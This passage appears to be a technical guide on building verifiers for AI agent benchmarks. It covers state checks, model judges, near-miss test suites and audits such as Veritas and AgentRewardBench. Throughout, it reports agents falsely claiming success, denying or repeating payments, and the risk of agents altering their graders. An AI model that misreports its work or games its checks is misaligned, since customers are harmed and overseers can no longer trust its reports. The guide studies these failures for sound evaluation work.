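Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this on its first turn. The simulated user then asked for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools hadn't returned. In response, the agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result, and on a later turn it ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and another 155 points.

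The run passed the checks on required calls, arguments and order, because the log contained all four calls in the right sequence and these checks allow extra calls. It also passed the reply check, because the agent correctly reported the points earned by the purchase. But the run failed the state check, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

The designer could have caught the repeat by limiting the agent to one payment call. That limit would also fail an agent that retried after a declined payment, unless the rule counted only successful calls. Checking the balance avoids this problem because the result depends on what happened to the customer's account, not on how many attempts the agent needed.

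Another checkout had no such state check. The agent charged $55, falsely told the customer that it hadn't, and charged $55 again after the customer agreed. When the customer asked only for a receipt, the agent made a third payment. The run passed all the programmed checks. A person who reviewed it without seeing the checks rejected it because of the last payment. The run would also have failed a state check requiring exactly one new payment.

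### When to add a process check

To choose how to check each duty in a task, a designer can ask whether breaking it would change the end state. If it would, the designer should use a state check. This applies to the number of payments, the amount of a refund and the status of a ticket.

If an agent could break a duty and still leave the records correct, the designer should confirm that the duty appears in the policy or the user's request before writing a rule for it. A bank's requirement to validate before a transfer justifies an ordering rule, and a ban on touching other customers' appointments justifies a forbidden call. The rule should require only what the policy does, such as validating before executing, and not list every lookup along the way. If the duty is in neither the policy nor the request, the agent couldn't have known about it, and a check would only test whether the agent works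 the way the task's author would.

A designer who controls the application can move some duties from the second group to the first. The application could record the customer and time of each successful identity check in a table, and the verifier could compare that time with the time of the refund. The software can also enforce the order of the steps. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*'s onboarding tasks, the system refuses to finalise an account before the agent has configured it and sent the verification email, so an account marked as final is enough evidence that the earlier steps took place.

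## Using a language model as judge

Designers can't use a rule about tool calls to check whether "fine, whatever" meant yes, or whether an agent properly explained why it refused a refund. For such requirements, they use a model judge, a language model that grades a reply or a whole run. Model judges handle varied wording much better than programs do, but they sometimes accept false claims or give the same answer different verdicts.

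### Requirements that need a reader

Suppose an airline requires its agents to state the $50 change fee before a customer agrees to a new flight. A program that searches the agent's messages for "$50" would pass "You won't have to pay the usual $50" and fail "The change costs fifty dollars". A language model judge can check whether the agent actually told the customer about the fee.

There are also many good ways to word an explanation. For example, a customer who can't return an item needs to know why and what they can do instead. The designer can list the points a complete explanation must contain and have the judge check for each one.

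Tone is harder to judge because people disagree about it too. The criterion "the reply is polite" leaves the judge to set the standard, whereas "the reply doesn't blame the customer for the late delivery" gives it something specific to check.

Some faults lie only in what a message implies. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated company for a working day, with other language models playing its colleagues. On checks of discretion and fairness, agents most often failed by revealing a secret while declining to share it. For example, an agent might reply that it can't discuss the Leeds closure when a colleague had asked only about next year's budget. A program that searched for the confidential document's wording would miss the hint.

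### Reading the reply or the whole run

A reply judge reads only the text visible to the user. It can decide whether the agent stated the fee, but not whether the airline charged it. A trajectory judge also reads the tool calls and their results, so it can detect that an agent issued a refund and then told the customer the refund had been refused. Microsoft's STATE-Bench uses a trajectory judge for the requirements that its database comparison doesn't cover. *CRM-Agent-Bench* uses a reply judge.

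Reading more of the run can also mislead a judge, because a trajectory often includes the agent's own account of what it did. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a WorkArena++ run in which the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although the list had no filter. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

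A trajectory judge needs some evidence not written by the agent, such as tool results or a state diff. Yu and colleagues give their three judges a diff for this purpose.

### How CRM-Agent-Bench restricts its judge

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, GPT-5-mini grades the replies. It receives the user's instruction, the criteria and the agent's visible messages, but no tool calls, tool results or records. The prompt marks the conversation as untrusted, so that an agent can't pass by writing that it has met every criterion.

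For each criterion, the judge must answer yes or no, quote the exact words that support its answer and explain the decision. It must also say whether the agent contradicted itself. A program then checks that the quoted words occur in the conversation. This catches invented quotations, but the judge can still misread a real one. If the judge gives no valid output in three attempts, the benchmark excludes the run instead of counting it as a failure.

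The judge can't pass a run that the programs fail, so a convincing message about a refund doesn't make up for a missing refund. But it can fail a run by itself. Of the 592 failed runs by six agents, 110 failed only because of a poor reply, more than failed any other kind of check alone, so a judge that is too strict would noticeably lower the scores.

To test its language model judge, *CRM-Agent-Bench* had three people rate 108 of the judge's decisions, two to each decision. The raters read only what the judge had read. They agreed with each other on 96 decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 92 of those. In the other four, both people accepted the reply and the judge rejected it, so this judge seems to err on the strict side.

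The sample was deliberately chosen to include many failures (51, against 57 passes), so the 92 out of 96 is not an accuracy rate for the whole benchmark. It also doesn't show that the accepted replies were true, because neither the raters nor the judge could see whether the agent had done what it said.

### Judges and rules compared with experts

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, including WebArena, WorkArena and WorkArena++. They compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rules and with 12 model judges. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

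When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had the opposite weakness. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed were real successes. The effect on the published scores would have been large, as the success rates on WebArena show:

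| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the rules also both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found GPT-4o better by nine percentage points.

The low figure for the rules is only partly evidence against state checks, because many WebArena tasks are questions, and its rules can require an exact answer. One rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name. But the rules also seemed too strict on WorkArena++, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 8.1% under the rules and 18.4% according to the experts.

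Two of the judges' weaknesses matter especially in business software. First, a judge can credit an agent with an action it never took. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that it had bought it. A check for a new order would have failed this run. Second, judges were very poor at spotting possible side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged an agent for unnecessary actions that might have side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. A state diff is a much better way to find such changes.

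These judges are from 2024 and early 2025. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) report much better results with a newer judge. They built 65 synthetic websites with 369 tasks and graded every run twice. Programs checked the requests in the website's server log, and a judge based on Gemini 3.5 Flash read the same log together with screenshots and a written rubric.

The judge and the programs agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 runs. People then audited 120 of them. After weighting the results to represent the full set, Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that the judge was right on 92.2% of outcomes and the programs on 88.9%. With so few runs audited, the 3.3-point gap could be due to chance, so the audit is better evidence that the two were about equally accurate than that the judge was more accurate.

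The newer model probably explains part of the improvement over AgentRewardBench. The server log may also have helped, since it records what the website received rather than the agent's own account of its actions. The tasks also differ, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Easy test cases would have hidden most of the errors. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also tested both graders on 549 prepared cases, which were correct human demonstrations, the same demonstrations cut short, and empty runs. The programs were right on 98.9% of these and the judge on 98.2%. Agents make subtler mistakes than doing nothing or stopping early, so a designer should also test a judge on runs by real agents.

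### Judges with and without written checks

CoworkerBench shows how much a judge depends on written instructions. Each of its 566 checks specifies one thing the agent must or must not do and includes examples of what the judge should accept and reject. In one task, the agent manages a TV station's schedule, and a network broadcast displaces a show that an advertiser paid for. The agent must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing.

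DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reads the messages and files left at the end of the day, decides whether the agent passed each check, and quotes its evidence. It can also mark a check as undecidable, which leaves the run without a score. Reviewers who didn't know the judge's answers agreed with it on 93.1% of checks, and with each other on 90.4%. They then settled their differences on 150 runs, and the judge's overall verdict matched theirs on 94.7% of them. In all eight mismatches, the judge passed a run that the reviewers failed.

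This judge was too lenient when it erred, whereas the *CRM-Agent-Bench* judge was too strict. Designers therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge and have to compare each one with human labels on the benchmark's own tasks. They should also make this comparison separately for each kind of requirement, since reviewers and the judge agreed on only 81.7% of answers for confidentiality checks, compared with 93.6% for the rest.

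Barres and colleagues then removed the written checks. Five current models read 446 runs three times each and judged whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five failed only 22–38% of the runs that the judge with checks had failed. In two of the TV station runs, the agent offered the advertiser a slot without approval. The models approved of the agent's day in all 30 readings of these runs, and in 19 of them they described the offer and found nothing wrong with it.

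The broader question accounts for only a small part of the gap, through runs that were judged good overall despite one mistake. Among runs that a judge approved despite a failed check, the judge identified the mistake and excused it in 14%, left it out of its assessment in 47%, and described what the agent had done as correct in 39%.

Current models can apply a company's rules fairly well if someone writes them down, but they are poor at working out for themselves what the company expects. A designer who uses a model as judge doesn't have to list acceptable wordings, but still has to decide what a good run requires.

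### Different verdicts on the same answer

To test repeatability, Sediqin and colleagues ran the programs that grade Agents' Last Exam five times on saved outputs. The verdict on each of the 108 tasks was the same in all five runs.

*Veritas* tested the model judge used in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with 500 tasks. The judge compares each answer with a list of factual claims. The auditors set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero and gave it identical input twice. It changed its verdict on 72 tasks, or 14.4%. A low temperature is therefore not enough to make a judge repeatable.

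The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. This is a serious fault, because accepting different wording is the main reason to use a judge. Even when the answer repeated the reference claims word for word, the judge accepted every claim on only 475 of the 500 tasks.

It was no better with arithmetic. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, so if the correct figure is 200, it should accept 208 and reject 212. On 100 tasks it rejected values that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted values that were 6% off. A program can apply the same rule without error. With a for the answer and r for the reference value, the test is:

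|a − r| ≤ 0.05 × |r|

The judge in CoworkerBench was steadier, giving the same verdict all three times on 98.1% of 1,057 runs, even at a temperature of 1.0. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so they show only that repeatability varies widely and that designers should measure it.

Designers can reduce random errors by taking a majority of three votes, as Sediqin and colleagues do. If each vote is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

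3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.1, this is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. But voting doesn't help when every vote has the same error. In the TV station runs, a majority vote would still have approved the unauthorised offer.

### False success

The refund that Banerjee's agent reported but never made is an example of false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a job but the records contradict it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found 616 cases among 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, or 36%. In another 44% of the failed runs, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, asked a further question or handed the customer to a person. The remaining runs were ambiguous.

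The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. This may be because telecom customers can check their own phones and tell the agent that the problem remains, although there were only 15 telecom cases.

The study then tested whether five judges could distinguish false successes from real ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the run without the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat confident statements such as "your refund has been processed" as evidence of success, regardless of what had happened.

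*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against judges. The test contained only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A perfect judge would reject every run and score about 0.5.

A much simpler classifier, which learned from the frequency of words and word pairs, did better on τ²-bench, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, it would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. About half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms. Because the classifier learns only the wording typical of failed runs, its score fell to about 0.69 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. It could be useful for monitoring live work, where nobody knows the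 correct end state in advance. A benchmark that already has the correct end state can check the database instead.

The judges in this test are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the CoworkerBench results suggest that better models haven't solved the wider problem of judges approving failed runs.

Newer agents still make false claims. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed 17 false claims of completion by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 97 professional tasks. They used a program to search the agent's last message for a claim of success, then reran the benchmark's own grader to check the outcome. They gave both pieces of evidence to a judge to assess how serious the false claim was, not to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

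### Choosing between the three kinds of check

Model judges are also slower than programs. The judges in the false-success tests took about four seconds per call. In CoworkerBench, grading took a median of 14 minutes per run, almost as long as the 15 minutes the agent took to do the work.

| | State check | Process check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Much design work per task, very little per run | Needs detailed knowledge of tools and policy, very little per run | Criteria are quick to draft but need testing against people; every run needs model calls |
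| **Repeatability** | Same verdict for the same end state | Same verdict for the same log | Ranges from nearly always the same to changing on one task in seven |
| **Coverage** | Stored results, plus unwanted changes if it uses a diff | Required, forbidden and ordered calls | Meaning, disclosures, consent and tone |
| **Typical error** | Fails a good result the designer didn't foresee, or misses damage in unchecked records | Fails a valid route, or passes a harmful extra call | Believes a confident claim, overlooks a lapse or rejects a paraphrase |

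When two kinds of evidence conflict, the designer needs a rule for which one takes precedence. *Veritas* has its generated verifiers use the records whenever the records can show whether a requirement was met, and consult the trajectory only for what the records can't show.

For the flight change, state checks can confirm the new date and a single $50 charge, and a process check can find the customer's last message before the agent changed the booking. The judge then only has to read the conversation up to that message and decide whether the customer knew about the fee and agreed to pay it.

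## Testing whether the verifier accepts wrong work

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Before releasing a task, a designer should test the verifier on a small set of runs whose correct verdicts they already know.

### A test suite for one task

The keyboard return task needs only seven test runs. Its verifier checks that the keyboard is marked "returned" (c1), that one $120 refund with a note went to the right card (c2), that the headset is still marked "delivered" (c3), and that the order has exactly one refund (c4).

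| Test run | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| Different note and an extra lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | fail |
| Refund paid, keyboard still "delivered" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fail |
| Refund sent to a gift card | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | fail |
| Headset also changed to "returned" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fail |
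| Second refund, of $80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | fail |

The last four are near misses, which are deliberately wrong runs that differ from a correct one in a single step or value. If the shop's tools can't produce one of their end states, the designer can edit the database directly, because the verifier reads only the end state.

When a reference solution fails, the fault may lie outside the verifier. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions for 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 22 failed. It attributed these failures to its own set-up and excluded those tasks.

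If the do-nothing run passes, the verifier isn't testing whether the agent did any work. A near miss that passes points to a missing or loose check. A harmless variant that fails shows the verifier requires something the task doesn't.

The designer should also repeat the whole suite from a fresh snapshot. If a verdict changes, it may depend on the clock, a random identifier or an unfinished background job. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed a Terminal-Bench task because its verifier gave opposite verdicts on repeated runs of the same test case.

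Yin and colleagues also test the suite itself with three useless verifiers. One accepts everything, one rejects everything, and one accepts only the reference solution. A good suite exposes all three, but it needs a harmless variant to expose the last.

If an agent can alter the verifier, the scores are meaningless, so grading must run where the agent cannot change it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem across many benchmarks.

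### Deleting one check at a time

A suite can give the right verdict on every run and still leave some checks untested. To find out whether a check is tested, the designer deletes it, reruns the suite and sees whether any verdict changes. This is a form of mutation analysis, a technique from the 1970s that *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) defines as making faulty versions of a program to see whether its tests detect the faults.

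The verdict is the product of the checks, so deleting check cᵢ changes it only for a run in which:

cᵢ = 0 and every other check = 1

Each check therefore needs its own near miss. An agent that returns both items and refunds both fails c3 and c4 together. Deleting either check would still leave the verdict at "fail", so this run can't show that both work. A task with 44 checks, the largest number in EnterpriseOps-Gym, would need at least 44 near misses.

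Sometimes a designer can't construct a run that fails only a given check. For example, if the software refuses to save a refund without a payment method, a check for a missing payment method never changes the verdict, so the designer can safely remove it.

Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to the verifiers of 222 tasks and kept only the tasks whose test suites detected every change. A crash didn't count as detection, because both the original and the changed verifier had to return a valid verdict.

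This test can't reveal that a check is missing. If the designer had forgotten c4, a suite built around the other three checks would pass the deletion test, and the verifier would still accept the double refund. The designer therefore has to base near misses on the task and the company's policy as well as on the checks.

### Near misses that are really wrong

*Veritas* produces near misses mechanically from the reference solution, by leaving out one action or changing one value to a neighbouring one. For the keyboard, this could mean skipping the refund or paying $119. Adding an unnecessary lookup produces a harmless variant. The method takes little effort and doesn't depend on the verifier's author to think of each case.

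A single wrong value can also spread through a job and leave all the records consistent. Suppose an agent orders 15 chairs instead of 50, then records a delivery and an invoice for 15. A verifier that only compares the three records with each other will pass the run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which covers workflows across several applications, reports that most automatically extracted verifiers had this weakness. The remedy was to tie the checks to values from the correct solution, then insert errors at different points and see whether any later check caught them.

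Numbers with a tolerance need test values on both sides of the limit. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes tests that shift a correct number by 0.5 to 10 times the tolerance, including 0.99 and 1.01 times. If a refund may be off by up to $1, a $120 refund should pass at $120.99 and fail at $121.01. The paper's checking programs accepted all 7,065 altered outputs that were still valid, whereas the model judge in MCP-Atlas made many mistakes near its limit.

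The designer also has to confirm that each near miss is wrong, or the count of gaps in the tests will be too high. In *Veritas*, the auditors cut short or damaged correct solutions to Terminal-Bench tasks, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions. When the auditors read those 44, they found that 34 still met every requirement. Some cuts, for example, had removed only a line that printed a message. The other ten exposed real gaps in the tests.

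Tests for the absence of something need special care because they also find nothing when they break. Yin and colleagues removed a Terminal-Bench task whose verifier opened a page in a browser and passed the run if no alert appeared. The run therefore also passed when the browser failed to start. Similarly, if an error leaves a state diff empty, the verifier will report that the agent made no unwanted changes. Running the verifier on a near miss with one unwanted change tests whether the diff is working.

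### The agent that did nothing

Designers need these tests because a verifier can pass an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran such an agent on τ-bench, which compares the final database with a correct one. The agent returned immediately, yet passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

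The cause was tasks where the agent should refuse the request. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the restriction and explains it. The database should end up unchanged, so an agent that never reads the request and does nothing also leaves it in the correct state. Some tasks also require certain text in the reply, but this one didn't.

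Repeating the tasks doesn't help, because an agent that does nothing passes the same ones every time. Another useless agent, which replied with all the data it could find, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It did slightly better than the agent that does nothing because, for a few tasks, the verifier only checks that the reply contains a short string such as "4".

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers how a benchmark sets up tasks, grades them and reports results. For state checks, the criteria are whether the verifier accepts every successful outcome, whether it examines records outside the task, and whether a trivial change could pass. The checklist also includes providing a solver that completes the tasks automatically and the scores of trivial agents.

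Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed grading flaws in seven. Only one of the ten had reported a trivial agent's score. Producing that score takes almost no effort, and a manager who sees an airline score of 45% needs to know that an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

### Grading a refusal

A benchmark without refusal tasks would favour an agent that grants every request, so it is better to keep these tasks and ask for evidence that the agent made a decision.

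The evidence of a refusal can be a record, a lookup or a message. If the airline's policy is to log refused refunds, the verifier can look for a new log entry with the right reason. Otherwise, it can require the agent to look up the booking before refusing, much like the lookups SOPBench requires. A model judge can also read the reply and decide whether the agent clearly refused.

Another remedy, used in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to pair each refusal task with an almost identical one that the agent should carry out. The two differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction, a conflicting record or a broken tool. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

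An agent that always refuses scores zero on these pairs, and so does one that always acts. If an agent ignores the request and acts at random with probability p, its chance of getting a pair right is:

p × (1 − p) ≤ ¼

The maximum is at p = ½, so guessing can't earn more than 25% on average.

The remedies leave different gaps. In this table, the second agent refuses every customer without looking anything up, and logs the refusal if asked to.

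| Remedy | Agent that does nothing | Agent that refuses everyone | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry for the refusal | fails | may pass | The policy may not require a log |
| Required lookup | fails | fails | The customer may never get an answer |
| Judge reads the reply | fails | may pass | The judge can make mistakes |
| Paired task | fails the pair | fails the pair | Someone has to write twice as many tasks |

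Pairing corrects the score but doesn't check whether the agent actually refused. If the verifier only compares databases, an agent that acts correctly in one task and stays silent in the other still passes the pair. Liu and colleagues therefore add two tests to pairing when a task involves changing data. A program checks whether the agent made the critical change, and a judge checks whether its final message refuses or asks for clarification.

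Using both tests catches agents that act first and refuse later. In one case, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no window seat on the next one and reports that it can't rebook. The message sounds like a proper refusal, but the user no longer has a flight.

The benchmark has 263 pairs. The best of 17 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of them right, and 13 agents got fewer than half. For the task that the agent should carry out, the program checks only that the agent went ahead, not that the result was right. A benchmark of business software should run its full set of state checks on that task.

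For most refusal tasks, a required lookup and a judged reply are probably enough, plus a log entry if the policy requires one. Pairing is worth the extra work when a benchmark is meant to measure how well agents decide between acting and refusing.

### The audit of τ²-bench

The year after the checklist appeared, *Veritas* tested the verifiers of τ²-bench. The auditors used the reference solution to each of 146 airline and banking tasks to build a test suite for that task, and ran every test in a fresh copy of the software.

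| What the verifier did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Accepted all correct runs and rejected all wrong ones | 89 |
| Rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near miss | 33 |
| Matched the do-nothing run to the correct database | 24 |

On the 33 tasks with leaky verifiers, the checks caught 53% of the near misses on average. An agent that skipped a required step or got a value slightly wrong therefore had about an even chance of passing. The share of false passes on those tasks could be below half, because real agents may rarely make these mistakes. To estimate the effect on published scores, someone would have to check the passing runs by hand.

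The 24 tasks in the last row were all airline tasks in which the agent shouldn't change anything, and their scores ignored which tools it called. The only remaining check was whether the reply contained certain information. Because 23 of the tasks didn't require any, the do-nothing run got full marks on them. The successor to τ-bench therefore still had the flaw that Zhu and colleagues described in the original.

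None of the verifiers rejected a harmless variant. This is mildly reassuring, but the variants were easy ones, such as a correct run with an extra lookup. They don't test whether a verifier accepts a different way of solving the task.

Developers who already use τ²-bench can keep using it and report results on the 89 fully discriminating tasks separately to see whether the ranking of their agents changes.

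### Finding faults by reading the code

*Veritas* also audited Agents' Last Exam, the set of professional tasks in which Sediqin and colleagues looked for false claims of completion. Its graders are programs that differ for each task, and the 82 in the audit ran to about 43,000 lines of code. The auditors used a language model to read them and list suspected faults, then tested the suspicions in stages:

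1. The model reported 723 suspected faults, of which 715 cited code that existed.
2. A second model tried to refute each one, with any doubt counting against it, and 158 survived.
3. The auditors ran a counterexample for 70 of these on the real grader. They confirmed 36 and refuted two. One test failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks.

The 36 confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 graders, or about a third. Including suspicions that the second model upheld but a real test did not confirm would raise the total to 62. The count of 36 is safer, though it probably misses some faults.

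One task was to load transaction data into a new system. The grader compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". A company with that result couldn't send correct invoices. Testing the grader on a near miss, with one transaction assigned to the wrong customer, would have exposed the fault.

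In another task, which involved estimating survival times, the grader searched the agent's script for five text patterns. It passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Of the 158 suspicions that the second model did not reject, 91 were that a grader was too lenient and 29 that it was too strict.

These are the same graders that proved perfectly repeatable when Sediqin and colleagues tested them, but a consistent grader can be wrong every time.

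Using language models to look for errors in tasks is cheap enough to do for any benchmark. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instructions, solution and grader for contradictions. A full audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. The method found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified in part of one benchmark, and the creators of another benchmark confirmed 12 of the problems it reported. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an auditing agent that can also run code, and applies it to 168 benchmarks.

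The model's suspicions still need testing. In the Agents' Last Exam audit, 83% of the suspicions that the second model rejected described intended behaviour or exaggerated a fault's severity. A designer can use the model's list to think of near misses, then check whether the verifier accepts each one.

### Letting an agent write the verifier

Since verifiers take so much work, designers may want an agent to write them. In *Veritas*, a coding agent receives the task and the starting data but no reference solution, and writes a program that judges later runs. The agent also gets a list of the evidence the verifier will have, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airlines, and nine principles for writing checks.

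To score the results, the researchers compared each verifier's verdicts with those of the official verifier, after removing tasks and runs on which the official verdict was faulty. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A missing verdict counts as an error.

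On 58 τ²-bench tasks, *Veritas* scored 0.79, while seven ordinary coding agents using the same language model scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Its 0.06 lead over the best of them, Claude Code, could be luck, since two runs of Claude Code with identical settings differed by 0.08. The researchers had also developed *Veritas* on these tasks. Its gain over OpenCode, the agent they built it on, is more convincing, since OpenCode scored 0.56. Most of that gain depended on the writing principles. Without them, the agent added more checks, rejected more correct runs and scored 0.25.

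One banking task shows how the list of evidence helps. The agent under test must verify a customer's identity and record that it did so. The researchers removed the recording step from a correct run but left the conversation unchanged. OpenCode's verifier accepted the altered run because the customer had given her date of birth. The verifier from *Veritas* checked the database for the record and rejected the run.

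Agent-written verifiers reject too much correct work. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers and tested these on 4,993 prepared solutions. On the 80 tasks that depended on the state of the software, the verifiers rejected 85.2% of wrong solutions on average but accepted only 27.7% of correct ones. *Veritas* had the same problem on Terminal-Bench, where its verifiers accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. The two studies have three researchers in common, so they are not fully independent.

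A test with only wrong solutions would have made these verifiers look good. Yin and colleagues score them with both rates:

score = (% of correct solutions accepted) + (% of wrong solutions rejected) − 100

A verifier that rejects everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. Rejecting everything was a common failure. In results from nine of the models, 88–96% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that had rejected every solution to their task. The best model overall, GPT-6-astra, accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones, for a score of 62.1. On the state tasks alone, it accepted 31.0% of correct solutions.

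Many of the mistakes were small. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to close a credit card. GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. In a retail task, another GPT-6-astra verifier identified office items with a keyword list that didn't include headphones, and it also rejected every correct solution.

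The model had tested the credit card verifier with its own solution, but it ran out of permitted test runs before any solution passed. It acknowledged this and submitted the verifier anyway. A benchmark designer usually has a reference solution, which the model lacked, and running it would have exposed the mistake immediately.

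## Finding correct work that was marked as failed

Verifiers written by people reject correct work too. In the keyboard return, suppose the shop's software limits each card refund to $100. A sensible agent might send two refunds of $60, but the verifier checks for exactly one refund of $120, so it would fail the run.

Near misses and do-nothing runs can't reveal this fault, because they test whether a verifier accepts wrong work. Harmless variants of the reference solution help only if the designer thinks of them, and a designer who had thought of two $60 refunds would probably have made the verifier accept them. Someone has to read the runs marked as failed to find correct solutions that nobody thought of.

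### Valid solutions that surprise the designer

Many tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had valid solutions that the designers hadn't anticipated. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task about customising the background of the code editor VS Code. The designers marked it as impossible because the built-in options weren't enough, but they hadn't considered that an agent could install an extension. Another task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, but the reference answer didn't allow for both.

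The designers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before they released OSWorld in 2024, but they still received about 300 reports of problems.

Reviewers can find some faults by reading the verifier's code. *Veritas* recounts how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real programs. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject a valid solution. Agents may never write the solutions that those tests would reject, so this figure isn't an error rate. Reviewers can examine failed runs to find out how often the tests actually reject correct work.

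### How to audit failed runs

The designer draws a random sample of failed runs, with some from each agent and each type of task. At least two people read each run without seeing each other's labels, and choose one of four:

| Label | Meaning | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent didn't do what the task asked | Keeps the verdict |
| Checker error | The agent did the task, but the verifier rejected it | Corrects the check and grades the stored runs again |
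| Broken task | No agent could have passed, for example because a website was down | Repairs or removes the task |
| Unclear | The saved evidence doesn't settle the question | Saves more evidence in future runs |

The readers also need to know which evidence to trust. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had reviewers start with the state of the website, then look at screenshots, the results of the agent's actions, its final answer and, last, its own notes.

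Reviewers changed a failure to a success if the only fault was harmless extra text or a different order that the task hadn't ruled out. They didn't change the mark for half-finished forms or for claims that appeared only in the agent's notes. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report. It described substantial progress in its notes, but the reviewers kept the run marked as a failure.

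Mixing some passed runs into the sample is worthwhile because readers who know that every run failed may be too ready to agree with the verifier, or too eager to prove it wrong. The passed runs also let the designer estimate how often the verifier passes incorrect work.

### An audit of five benchmarks

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs marked as failed in public collections. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled every run independently, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed.

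Dong and colleagues used the label the two groups of people agreed on, or a majority vote if the groups disagreed. For the other 46 runs, they used the label both models had given.

| Benchmark | What the verifier reads | Failed runs | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
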